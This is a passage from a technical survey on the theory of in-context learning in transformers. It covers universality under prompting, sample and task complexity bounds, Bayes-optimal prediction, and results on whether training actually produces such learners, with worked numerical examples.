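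If $x$ is a single number, a prompt vector $p$ affects the prediction only through its inner products with three vectors $r_1$, $r_2$ and $v$, which depend on the weights. It receives the score $x\,(r_1^\top p) + r_2^\top p$ and contributes the value $v^\top p$. The aim is to reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the kernel-weighted average described earlier. For a sample $(x_i, y_i)$ and bandwidth $h$, the prompt vector has to satisfy

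$$r_1^\top p = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad r_2^\top p = -\frac{x_i^2}{2h^2} + \beta, \qquad v^\top p = y_i.$$

The first two equations match the attention score to the exponent of the Gaussian kernel, apart from terms that cancel in the softmax. The third supplies the output. The constant $\beta$ raises the scores of all prompt vectors equally.

In the squares example, the samples are 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 4, and $h = 0.5$. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and the weights happen to give $r_1 = (1,1,0)$, $r_2 = (0,1,1)$ and $v = (1,0,1)$. For the sample 1 → 1, the three inner products must be 4, 8 and 1, so $p = (-1.5, 5.5, 2.5)$. The samples 0 → 0 and 2 → 4 give $(-5, 5, 5)$ and $(5, 3, -1)$. With these three vectors as its prompt, the head predicts 0.12, 1.21 and 3.64 at the queries 0, 1 and 2, which match the estimator's predictions to two decimals.

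The constant $\beta$ limits how much the query attends to itself. With $\beta = 0$, the query 2 would give itself about a quarter of its attention, and the prediction would fall from 3.64 to 3.24. With $\beta = 10$, that share is below 0.002 percent.

An input with $d$ coordinates gives $d + 2$ equations for each prompt vector. These equations have a solution if the corresponding $d + 2$ vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Independent normal random weights satisfy this condition with probability one, provided the network's vectors have at least $d + 2$ coordinates. The same argument works when the maps into and out of the attention layer are also random.

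### The price in length and size

The theorem covers Hölder functions, which satisfy $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|^\alpha$ for some constants $L$ and $\alpha$, where $0 < \alpha \le 1$. With $\alpha = 1$, this just limits the function's slope. The inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$, possibly inside a space with many more dimensions. With $n$ prompt vectors built from noisy samples, the mean squared error falls like

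$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. No method that learns from such samples has a better worst-case rate. For $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 2$, halving the error takes four times as many prompt vectors, and for $d = 20$ it takes 2,048 times as many. This is still far better than Petrov and colleagues' bound, although theirs limits the error at every input and this one only the average.

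The prompt vectors also have to get longer. More samples allow a smaller bandwidth $h$, which makes the right-hand sides of the equations larger. The vectors' length can grow like $n^{2/(2\alpha+d)}$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 2$ this is $\sqrt n$, so with a hundred times as many vectors, each may be ten times as long. Giving the network's vectors more coordinates shortens the prompt vectors at first. But when the maps into and out of the attention layer are random as well, the query's attention to itself grows with the number of coordinates. $\beta$ then has to rise to compensate, and beyond some number of coordinates the prompt vectors get longer again.

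Hsu and Lai tested the construction on noisy samples of a smooth function on an ordinary sphere. The constructed prompts had almost exactly the same error as the kernel estimator. Hsu and Lai also trained prompts by gradient descent, the usual way of finding soft prompts. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the constructed ones. When all the weights were random, gradient descent found no useful prompts, probably because the attention scores were too large, but the construction still worked.

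### Prompts from a finite vocabulary

People who type a prompt choose words from a finite vocabulary, and each word has a fixed vector, so they can't choose arbitrary vectors. In *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Ma, Xu and Cai (2025) studied one-layer transformers whose prompts consist of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a finite list. The pairs don't have to be examples of the target function.

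If the attention applies a function $\sigma$ such as ReLU to each score separately, the output at a query $x$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, y_k\, \sigma(x_k^\top M x),$$

where $K$ is the number of different pairs available, $n_k$ counts how often the $k$-th pair appears, and the matrix $M$ depends on the weights. (A further fixed matrix that multiplies the outputs doesn't affect the argument.) However long the prompt is, it can only mix the same $K$ functions of $x$ in different amounts. Any function that is not such a mixture stays some fixed distance away, so the transformer is not universal.

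Softmax attention fails too, although its output is a ratio instead of a simple mixture. For a one-dimensional input, the numerator is a sum of at most $K$ exponentials, and unless it is zero everywhere, such a sum crosses zero at most $K - 1$ times. Softmax attention therefore cannot produce a function that swings clearly between positive and negative $K$ times. With 50,000 pairs, this argument excludes only functions that change sign at least 50,000 times, so the limit matters more in principle than in practice. There may be simpler functions that softmax attention cannot produce for other reasons.

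Positional encoding can remove the limit. Ma and colleagues study a version that adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position. The same token then has a different vector at each position, so a finite vocabulary can produce infinitely many vectors. If these come arbitrarily close to every point in the space, and the available outputs include 0, 1, −1 and $\sqrt 2$, the transformer is universal for a broad range of functions $\sigma$.

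The proof builds a feed-forward network out of the prompt. To add a hidden unit $a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$, it goes through the positions in order, using a word wherever that word plus the positional vector is close enough to the vector needed for $w$, and a filler with output 0 everywhere else. It repeats this until the outputs add up to roughly the coefficient $a$. For example, if $a$ is 0.3, eight usable positions with output $\sqrt 2$ and eleven with output −1 give $8\sqrt 2 - 11 \approx 0.314$. Reaching the closer value 0.296 takes 118 usable positions, plus fillers. The theorem gives no bound on the total length.

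The condition on the encodings can be weaker for particular functions. For ReLU, the vectors only need to be dense in a cube around the origin, and for plain exponentials, being dense in any small region is enough. Ma and colleagues have not extended the positive result to softmax attention or rotary encodings, so it doesn't yet apply to a typical language model. They also sketch a version in which every pair is a true example of the target function, under extra conditions on the vocabulary. Even then, someone must choose the examples and their positions to build the right network, whereas ordinary demonstrations aren't arranged for a particular set of weights.

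### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that almost any context, designed or not, has the same effect on the output as a change of weights. In a transformer block, attention passes its result to an MLP, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the result at the query without the context and $a'$ the result with it. If $a$ isn't zero, then

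$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\, a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

One can therefore delete the context, add $\Delta W$ to the weights, and get the same output. For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 2)$ and $a' = (2, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ -0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $(W + \Delta W)\,a = (2, 1)$, as required. In blocks where the attention result also bypasses the MLP, a bias has to change as well.

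The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one because all its rows are multiples of the same vector. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that satisfies the equation, but it can still be large if $a$ is close to zero. Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations differed by about $10^{-6}$.

The equation holds for random weights and for a context of gibberish, so it is not evidence that the model has learned anything. The change also depends on the query, because $a$ and $a'$ do, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes one change that has to work for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive changes that occur as the context grows token by token as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of added changes fits this description if one picks a suitable error function for each step.

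In experiments with transformers trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit changes with those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same demonstrations. The two kinds of change pointed in similar directions and reduced the test error similarly. In a one-layer model, they also fitted a single fixed weight change to the implicit changes for up to 100 queries. When fitted to enough queries, it closely reproduced the context's effect on new queries. These results suggest that training on linear functions produces weights that make a context act like useful fine-tuning, but the experiments did not cover models trained on text.

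### Why this does not explain learning from demonstrations

The random network from the squares example predicted 0.12, 1.21 and 3.64 with its soft prompt at the queries 0, 1 and 2, where the right answers are 0, 1 and 4. If a user instead gives it the samples directly, as the vectors $(x_i, 1, y_i)$, it predicts 5.6, 5.9 and 5.9. The network puts nearly all its attention on the last sample at every query, and it computes a value of 6 from that sample instead of 4.

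A transformer can be universal under prompting without pretraining, and this network is universal even though it doesn't learn from plain demonstrations. Universality therefore can't explain why pretrained models learn from the examples people write. An explanation has to show why pretraining produces weights that turn ordinary input-output pairs into useful scores and values, as the hand-built weights for gradient descent and kernel averages do.

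Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent can produce universal in-context approximators and whether models pretrained on internet text already are. Even if the pretrained models are, the prompts that control them may look nothing like a list of examples.

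## How many examples and training tasks are needed?

Learning functions in context involves two sample sizes: the number of training tasks, $T$, each a different function, and the number of demonstrations in a prompt, $n$. Developers supply the tasks once, during training, while users have to supply demonstrations in every prompt.

### Features from training, coefficients from the prompt

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, derived an error bound that contains both numbers. In their setting, every task is a weighted sum of the same basic functions,

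$$f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\, \psi_j(x),$$

and only the coefficients $\beta_j$ change from task to task. The demonstrations' outputs also contain noise.

Their model has two parts. A deep ReLU network turns each input into a list of $m$ features, $\phi(x)$. One linear attention layer then predicts

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\, \Gamma\, \phi(x),$$

where the matrix $\Gamma$ is part of the weights. This is the preconditioned gradient step that Hsu and colleagues used for polynomials, except that training now has to find the features as well as the matrix. The proof assumes that training reaches the best fit, meaning the weights with the lowest average squared error on the $T$ training prompts. Kim and colleagues say openly that they do not study whether it does.

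The functions take $d$ numbers as input and have smoothness $\alpha$, which roughly means that they have $\alpha$ bounded derivatives. If $n$ is at least of order $m \log m$, the risk is at most a constant times

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m\log m}{n} + \frac{m^2\log m}{T}.$$

The first term is the approximation error from using only $m$ features. The second comes from estimating $m$ coefficients from $n$ noisy demonstrations, and the third from estimating the $m^2$ entries of $\Gamma$ from $T$ tasks. Adding features reduces the first term and increases the other two. The first two balance when $m = n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$. If $T$ is also at least of order $mn$, the risk falls like

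$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor.

The minimax risk falls at this rate. It is the lowest worst-case risk that any method starting from scratch can guarantee for such functions.

With smoothness 2 and four inputs, the exponent is $1/2$, and halving the error takes 4 times as many demonstrations. With 16 inputs the exponent is $1/5$, and it takes 32 times as many. The number of tasks has to grow even faster, by a factor of 8 in the first case and 512 in the second. Dropping constants and logarithms gives these sizes:

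| Inputs | Error | Demonstrations | Features | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 16 | 0.05 | 3.2 million | 160,000 | 512 billion |

A prompt with 100,000 demonstrations of 16 inputs each would contain 1.7 million numbers. Smoothness alone is therefore too weak an assumption to explain learning from short prompts when there are many inputs. Fewer demonstrations are needed if the functions are much smoother in some directions than in others. For example, if 12 of the 16 inputs have smoothness 12 and the other four have smoothness 2, another theorem by Kim and colleagues implies that halving the error takes only 5.7 times as many demonstrations.

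### Smaller networks need fewer tasks

The number of training tasks needed depends largely on how much the model has to learn in training. Ching and colleagues reach the same rate with about $n^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\log^3 n$ training prompts. Their transformer fits local polynomials, which suit any smooth function, so it doesn't have to store features for a particular class. It also has few weights, which makes it less likely to overfit the training prompts. For 16 inputs and an error of 0.1, the number of tasks required falls from a billion to about 15,000, again ignoring constants.

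Their theorem also holds when training is imperfect, as long as the error on the training prompts exceeds the lowest possible value by no more than about the rate itself. The theorem still assumes that training gets this close, which is not guaranteed because the training problem is not convex.

Ching and colleagues trained on 32 million prompts drawn from 2 million functions. This is far more than the formula gives without its constant, which is about 480 prompts for their longest contexts of 35 demonstrations. Their network had several million weights, so the theorem's prompt count for a very small network is a poor guide to how much data is needed in ordinary training.

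A single linear attention layer, the simplest case, also needs few training tasks. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the layer is trained on linear functions with normally distributed coefficients, a small number of independent tasks is enough for it to predict nearly as well as the best ridge regression at a fixed prompt length.

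### When pretraining beats starting from scratch

Pretraining can also reduce the number of demonstrations that a prompt needs. Suppose the basic functions $\psi_j$ are unknown and fairly rough, with smoothness $\tau$ smaller than $\alpha$, but $m$ of them can still approximate every task with error $m^{-2\alpha/d}$. The best rate that a method using only the prompt can guarantee is $n^{-2\tau/(2\tau+d)}$. Kim and colleagues prove that their model reaches $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, because it learns the $\psi_j$ during pretraining.

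With four inputs, $\tau = 2$, $\alpha = 4$ and 1,000 demonstrations, a learner that starts from scratch has an error of about 0.03 and the pretrained model has an error of 0.01, ignoring constants. Reaching the lower error takes about 10 million training tasks. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) proves a bound with a similar split between what pretraining and the context provide. When tasks have enough structure in common and pretraining is rich enough, a short context is needed mainly to identify the task, because the model already has the other information it needs.

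Kim and colleagues also ask how few tasks could be enough for any method that learns from earlier tasks, whether or not it uses a transformer. For the rough basic functions, they show that the worst-case error is at least of order

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)} + (nT)^{-2\tau/(2\tau+d)}.$$

If $T$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the second term dominates, and the error of every method falls only at the slower rate for rough functions. This is consistent with the threshold in task diversity that Raventós and colleagues measured in experiments. But the bound leaves a wide range in which the threshold could lie. In the example, the second term drops to the level of the first at 10 tasks, whereas the proof that the transformer succeeds needs 10 million. Kim and colleagues do not close this gap.

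*Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) constructs distributions of tasks for which the error stays above a floor set by $n$, no matter how many training tasks the learner has seen, and even if it knows the distribution exactly. A learner can infer from independent training tasks which functions are likely, but not which one generated the new prompt.

Kim and colleagues' rate also fails for functions that are smooth except in a few places, if those places change from task to task. Fixed features have to cover every place where a function might be rough. Kim and colleagues conclude that all methods of this kind share the limitation, because their weights can't change once the prompt arrives. That conclusion seems too broad. The features in their model depend on one input at a time, but a deeper transformer can use the demonstrations to adjust its features,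 as in the constructions that imitate training a neural network within the prompt.

### Why training favors the Bayes-optimal predictor

Pretraining pushes the model toward a low average error over functions drawn from a prior, and the predictor with the lowest possible average error is by definition Bayes-optimal. For squared error, this predictor uses the demonstrations to update the probability of each function, then averages the functions' values at the query, weighted by the updated probabilities.

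The demonstrations 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 4 → 9 fit both $2x+1$ and $2x + 1 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-4)$. Suppose the prior contains only these two functions and gives the line a probability of 99 percent. Both fit perfectly, so the demonstrations leave the probabilities unchanged. At the query 7 the Bayes-optimal prediction is

$$0.99\cdot 15 + 0.01\cdot 105 = 15.9.$$

Neither function takes this value at 7, but no other answer has a lower expected squared error.

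To predict this way, a transformer only has to approximate the map from prompts to predictions that Bayes' rule defines, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains. It doesn't need to store a list of functions and probabilities. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, show how layers can do this for Gaussian processes, priors under which a function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Their transformer uses gradient descent to approximate both the mean of the prediction and its variance, which measures the prediction's uncertainty.

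*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) uses the Bayesian view to show that one model can adjust to the difficulty of a task. It proves that a large enough softmax transformer, fitted as well as possible to enough training tasks, comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. The training tasks mix functions of several smoothness levels. For a new function from the mixture, the error falls at the best rate for that function's smoothness, even though the prompt doesn't state the smoothness.

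The same holds for functions that depend on only $r$ linear combinations of their $d$ inputs, with $r$ replacing $d$ in the rate. With smoothness 2 and 16 inputs but only four relevant combinations, halving the error takes 4 times as many demonstrations instead of 32 times as many. The theorem shows that some number of training tasks is large enough, but does not give that number.

Ma, Wang and Samworth's lower bound also suits in-context learning better than a minimax bound does. Minimax bounds concern the worst function in a class, while training and testing usually measure an average over functions, which can be much lower. For example, if the prior contained only the zero function, a model could reach zero error without any demonstrations. They prove that for their priors, no predictor can beat the rate on average, even one that knows the distribution of test tasks.

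### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the risk of a model $M$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P)-f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P)-M_{\text{Bayes}}(P))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid \text{context})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

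The Bayes gap measures how far the model is from the best possible predictor. The posterior variance measures how uncertain the function's value still is after the demonstrations, and it is the same for every model. The two terms add because, for any prompt, the Bayes-optimal predictor's error averages to zero over the functions that remain possible.

In the example with two functions, a model that answers 15 has an expected squared error of $0.01 \cdot 90^2 = 81$. Better training could remove only the Bayes gap, which is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The other 80.19 is posterior variance. One more demonstration, 3 → 7, would remove all of it by ruling out the cubic function, which gives 5 at that input.

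The identity holds for any model with bounded predictions, but Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap only for a simplified transformer. This transformer encodes each demonstration as $m$ nonnegative numbers that sum to one, then averages these codes with equal weights, which gives something like a blurred histogram of the demonstrations. A second network takes the average and the query as input. Like the transformers without position information described earlier, this model can't count its demonstrations.

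Up to logarithms, the average Bayes gap over prompts of up to $n$ demonstrations is at most of order

$$m^{-2\gamma/(d+1)} + \frac{m}{nT} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes-optimal predictor responds to changes in the prompt. The proof assumes that moving one of $k$ demonstrations changes the prediction by at most an amount proportional to $1/k$. It also assumes bounded functions, bounded and independent inputs, and training that reaches the best fit.

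With the best choice of $m$, the sum of the first two terms decreases as $(nT)^{-2\gamma/(d+1+2\gamma)}$. For one input and $\gamma = 1$, this rate is $1/\sqrt{nT}$, so quadrupling either the length of the training prompts or the number of tasks halves the sum. Only more tasks reduce the $1/T$ term, because longer prompts give more information about the same functions and none about others. For 16 inputs and the same $\gamma$, halving the sum of the first two terms takes about 724 times as much training data. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* derives a rule for the same kind of trade-off between more tasks and more examples per task.

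Wakayama and Suzuki tested the joint dependence by training a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal prediction exactly. A formula with both $nT$ and $T$ explained 91 percent of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with only the number of tasks or only the prompt length explained 3 percent or less. These results support the general shape of the bound for a standard transformer, but not its exact exponents.

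The posterior variance depends on how hard the new task is. Wakayama and Suzuki show that when the prior mixes several families of functions, the variance is at most the minimax risk of the task's family plus an error from not yet knowing the family. This error falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The number needed to identify the family grows with the logarithm of the number of families, so going from 10 families to 100 roughly doubles it. In their experiment with two families, about three demonstrations were often enough.

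The exponential rate holds only if each new demonstration favors the true family by at least a fixed amount on average. This condition is hard to meet when one family contains another. If the true function is a line and the alternative is the family of all quadratics, the fitted quadratic approaches the line as demonstrations accumulate, so each new one does less to distinguish them. Confusing the families then reduces accuracy only slightly, but the theorem's exponential bound no longer applies.

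### Does it help to choose the examples?

All of these rates assume random demonstrations, but the choice of input can matter a great deal. In the example with two functions, repeating 1 → 3 would add no information, while 3 → 7 shows which function is correct. In *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints*, Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen ask whether it also helps to choose the inputs one at a time. They compare a learner whose inputs are fixed in advance for the whole class of functions with an adaptive learner, which picks each input after seeing the earlier outputs. They assume no noise and measure the largest error at any query, for the worst function in the class.

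One of their families shows how large the difference can be. Each function in it is the sum of ten bumps on the interval from 0 to 1. The first bump lies on a chosen half of the interval, the second on a chosen half of that half, and so on. Each bump is 1 at the center of its piece and 0 outside it. The learner has to find out which pieces were chosen.

An adaptive learner first queries the function at 1/4 and 3/4, the centers of the two halves. The smaller bumps are all zero at these points, so the value is 1 in the chosen half and 0 in the other. If the function is 1 at 3/4, the learner next queries it at 5/8 and 7/8 and subtracts the first bump, which it now knows. Again one result is 1 and the other is 0. After ten levels and 20 inputs, the learner knows the function exactly.

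With fixed examples, even 511 inputs are not enough. The ninth level has 512 possible pieces, so at least one contains no input. Two functions that both reach this piece and then continue into different halves of it have the same value at all 511 inputs. At the center of one of those halves they differ by 1, so any prediction there is off by at least 1/2 for at least one of the functions.

An adaptive learner can always ignore what it has seen and use a fixed list, so adaptivity never hurts. Whether it helps can depend on how much the learner is able to compute. Kratsios and colleagues compare learners without any limit on computation with ReLU networks of limited size, and they find an example of each of the four possible combinations:

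| Family | Unlimited learners | Limited ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| A single function | No difference | No difference |
| Nested bumps | Adaptive choice helps | Adaptive choice helps |
| A bump whose height is hard to compute | No difference | Adaptive choice helps |
| A bump whose location is hard to compute | Adaptive choice helps | No difference |

In the third family, the values at a few fixed inputs reveal where a further bump is and determine its height through a complicated formula. An unlimited learner can compute the height from those values. A small network can't, but if it is adaptive, it can look at the bump's location and observe the height directly. In the fourth family, the formula determines the location, and the learner has to find out whether a bump is there. An unlimited adaptive learner can compute the location and check it. A small network can't compute the location,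 so being allowed to choose where to look doesn't help it.

These families are built to separate the cases, and ordinary smooth functions behave differently. Information-based complexity is the study of how much data a numerical problem requires. An older theorem in that field covers classes such as all functions with a given bound on their derivatives. It shows that, with noise-free data, choosing inputs adaptively can at most halve the worst-case error of the best fixed inputs.

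## Does training on sampled functions produce such learners?

Ordinary training produces transformers that learn functions from their prompts. Garg and colleagues showed this with a transformer that never processed any text, and much of the later theory was developed to explain their results. The proofs that training succeeds cover far simpler networks, most of them with a single attention layer.

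### Linear functions from scratch

Garg and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture, using 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. Each training prompt contained a new linear function of 20 variables, with coefficients and inputs drawn from the standard normal distribution. The model had to predict every output in the prompt from the pairs before it, so training covered every number of demonstrations from 0 to 40. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used 32 million different functions.

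They also made the task harder in stages. At first only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero and a prompt held 11 pairs. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two pairs. Without these stages, the error for functions of 50 variables barely fell in 500,000 steps.

Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by 20, so a model that always answers zero scores 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations, where least squares is exact, and 0.0006 with 40. For a fixed set of demonstrations, the direction in which the prediction rose most steeply matched the coefficient vector $w$ almost perfectly. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, it matched the part of $w$ that the demonstrations determine.

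Memorization can't explain these numbers. If the model had stored all 32 million coefficient vectors and used the one closest to the new function, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and colleagues then trained a model on only 10,000 different vectors, for which the closest match would give an error of about 0.5. That model still did nearly as well as the original on new functions. A model trained on 1,000 vectors learned something useful but was less accurate.

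### Sparse functions, trees and small networks

The same method worked for three harder classes of functions, with a separate model trained on each. For linear functions that depend on only 3 of their 20 inputs, the transformer's error was 0.58 after 5 demonstrations and 0.09 after 10. Lasso's errors were 0.62 and 0.08.

In the second class, each function was a decision tree that checks the signs of four coordinates in turn and ends at one of 16 output values. After 100 demonstrations the transformer had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular program that adds up many small trees. Part of the gap came from the form of the inputs, since XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when Garg and colleagues gave it only the signs of the coordinates. The transformer had also trained on millions of trees from the same distribution, whereas XGBoost had to learn each tree from the prompt alone. So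 the comparison shows how much a well-matched prior helps, but it doesn't show that the transformer is a better general method for learning trees.

The last class consisted of two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units. After 100 demonstrations, the transformer's error was 0.17, the same as that of such a network trained on the demonstrations by gradient descent. The transformer could also learn linear functions, although its training had not included them as a separate class. Its errors on linear functions were 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 after 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations. These were close to the trained network's errors (0.37, 0.04 and 0.003) but much worse than those of least squares.

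### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Garg and colleagues tested the linear-function model on prompts from other distributions, and it stayed accurate on most of them. In one test, every demonstration had the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates, while the query almost always had a different one. The error with 40 demonstrations rose from 0.0006 to 0.004. A method that copies from nearby demonstrations would have done far worse. When all inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error fell to 0.0014 after only 20 demonstrations. With noisy outputs, the model's error closely matched that of least squares, including the peak when the number of demonstrations is close to the number of coefficients.

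When some directions varied much more than others, the model kept up with least squares for 10 demonstrations, and then its error stopped falling. Rescaling the inputs caused the worst failures. These are the errors with 40 demonstrations:

| Scaled by | Coefficients rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

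Least squares is exact in all eight cases. The model doesn't compute least squares in general, although the two nearly agree on prompts like those in training. Larger models usually had smaller errors on unfamiliar prompts, sometimes much smaller, even when their errors on ordinary prompts were almost the same as those of smaller models.

### A proof for one linear layer

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training succeeds for a single linear attention layer. Each prompt contains $N$ noise-free demonstrations of a random linear function. The inputs are normal with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of prompts and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the weights start small and in a special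 pattern, with many at zero.

Under these conditions the weights converge to a global optimum. Given $M$ demonstrations in a new prompt, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y = x^\top \Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. This is one preconditioned gradient step, the rule that Ahn et al. identified as the best for such a layer. Zhang and colleagues added the proof that training reaches it.

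The loss is non-convex because the prediction depends on a product of weights, so training could stall. For example, the loss $(1-cu)^2$, with weights $c$ and $u$, has zero gradient at $c = u = 0$ although its value there is 1, so training from that point would never begin. From $c = u = 0.1$, both weights grow slowly, then faster, until $cu = 1$. Zhang and colleagues prove that along the path of training, the squared length of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the remaining excess loss, which means training can't stall before it reaches the optimum. When Garg and colleagues trained their much larger model without the stages, the loss similarly stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply.

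The layer in the theorem is a much weaker learner than Garg and colleagues' transformer. For 20 standard normal inputs and $N = 40$, $\Gamma$ is 1.525 times the identity matrix. Zhang and colleagues' formula then gives an error of 0.34 with 40 demonstrations, on the scale where Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer reached 0.0006. More demonstrations at test time would reduce the error, but never below 0.12, because the division by 1.525 suits prompts of length 40 and is fixed in the weights. In general, one part of the error shrinks like $1/M$ and another like $1/N^2$, and only longer training prompts can reduce the second part.

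The formula also explains why rescaled inputs cause errors. If all inputs are three times as large as in training, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ is nine times as large but $\Gamma$ doesn't change, so with long prompts the prediction is nine times the correct value. This would give an error of at least 64 on Garg and colleagues' scale. Their transformer also does worse on rescaled inputs, but its error was only 0.58, so it must do more than a single step with a fixed matrix.

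Training on inputs with varying scales doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that the layer again reaches its optimum, but one fixed matrix can't suit every scale. In one of their examples, each coordinate's variance is drawn from an exponential distribution for every prompt, and the trained layer's predictions average only a third of the correct value. They also trained a GPT-2 model on such prompts. It handled large inputs better than a model trained at a single scale but still fell short of least squares at the largest scale tested.

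### Softmax attention, nonlinear functions and depth

Softmax attention makes the training problem harder because each weight in the average depends on all the tokens. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) avoid much of this difficulty by using a property of the normal distribution. Reweighting a normal distribution by $e^{ax}$ gives another normal distribution, with its mean shifted by $a$ times the variance. For normally distributed tokens, a softmax average over an infinitely long prompt is therefore a linear function of the query, so the layer behaves like linear attention.

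Boursier and Boyer prove that with long enough prompts, training a softmax attention layer stays close to training a linear one. The convergence proof for linear attention therefore extends to softmax, and the final risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The theorem doesn't give the required prompt length. Siyu Chen and colleagues had proved convergence with explicit rates in 2024, but only for inputs that vary equally in all directions. In Boursier and Boyer's experiments with five input variables, linear attention did better than softmax attention at each prompt length, and the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

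Softmax also changes which algorithm the layer learns. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves convergence for a softmax layer trained to imitate an ordinary gradient step on a classification problem. The trained layer takes a normalized gradient step instead.

For nonlinear functions, *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) proves that gradient descent on one softmax layer converges for almost any class of functions with limited slope. But the inputs come from a fixed list of $K$ vectors, and the number of demonstrations is at least of order $K^3$, so nearly every query has many exact copies in the prompt. The layer learns to put its attention on those copies and return their output. The experiments used four possible inputs and 100 demonstrations, so each input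 appeared about 25 times. The trained layer can handle a function that wasn't in its training data, but only by looking up values in the prompt. The theorem doesn't show that training teaches a transformer to fit a curve between the demonstrations.

Less has been proved about networks with more than one layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) surveys the proofs for softmax attention and finds only two that go beyond a single layer, both about discrete causal graphs. More is known about linear attention when all layers share the same weights, which is equivalent to running one layer in a loop. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proved that gradient flow brings such a network close to its optimum, but with a worse error bound than for a single step. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient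 Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) improved the analysis and showed that, with two or more loops, the trained network has a lower error than a single layer when prompts are long. A number of loops proportional to $\log d$ is enough for a very small error with $d$ inputs.

*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) allows any number of layers with separate weights. Its analysis uses a regime related to the neural tangent kernel, where the weights change so little during training that the network is almost a linear function of them. Results of this type can guarantee that the model fits its training prompts, but we can infer little from them about which learning rule it acquires. None of these theorems applies to a 12-layer softmax transformer trained the way Garg and colleagues trained theirs, so the evidence for such models is still experimental.

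### The task-diversity threshold

Garg and colleagues drew a new function for almost every prompt, while real training data contain a limited set of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues therefore trained transformers on a fixed pool of $M$ linear functions. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, but its coefficient vector always came from the pool. The functions had 8 variables, the noise in the outputs had variance 0.25, and a prompt held up to 16 input-output pairs. Their main model had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts.

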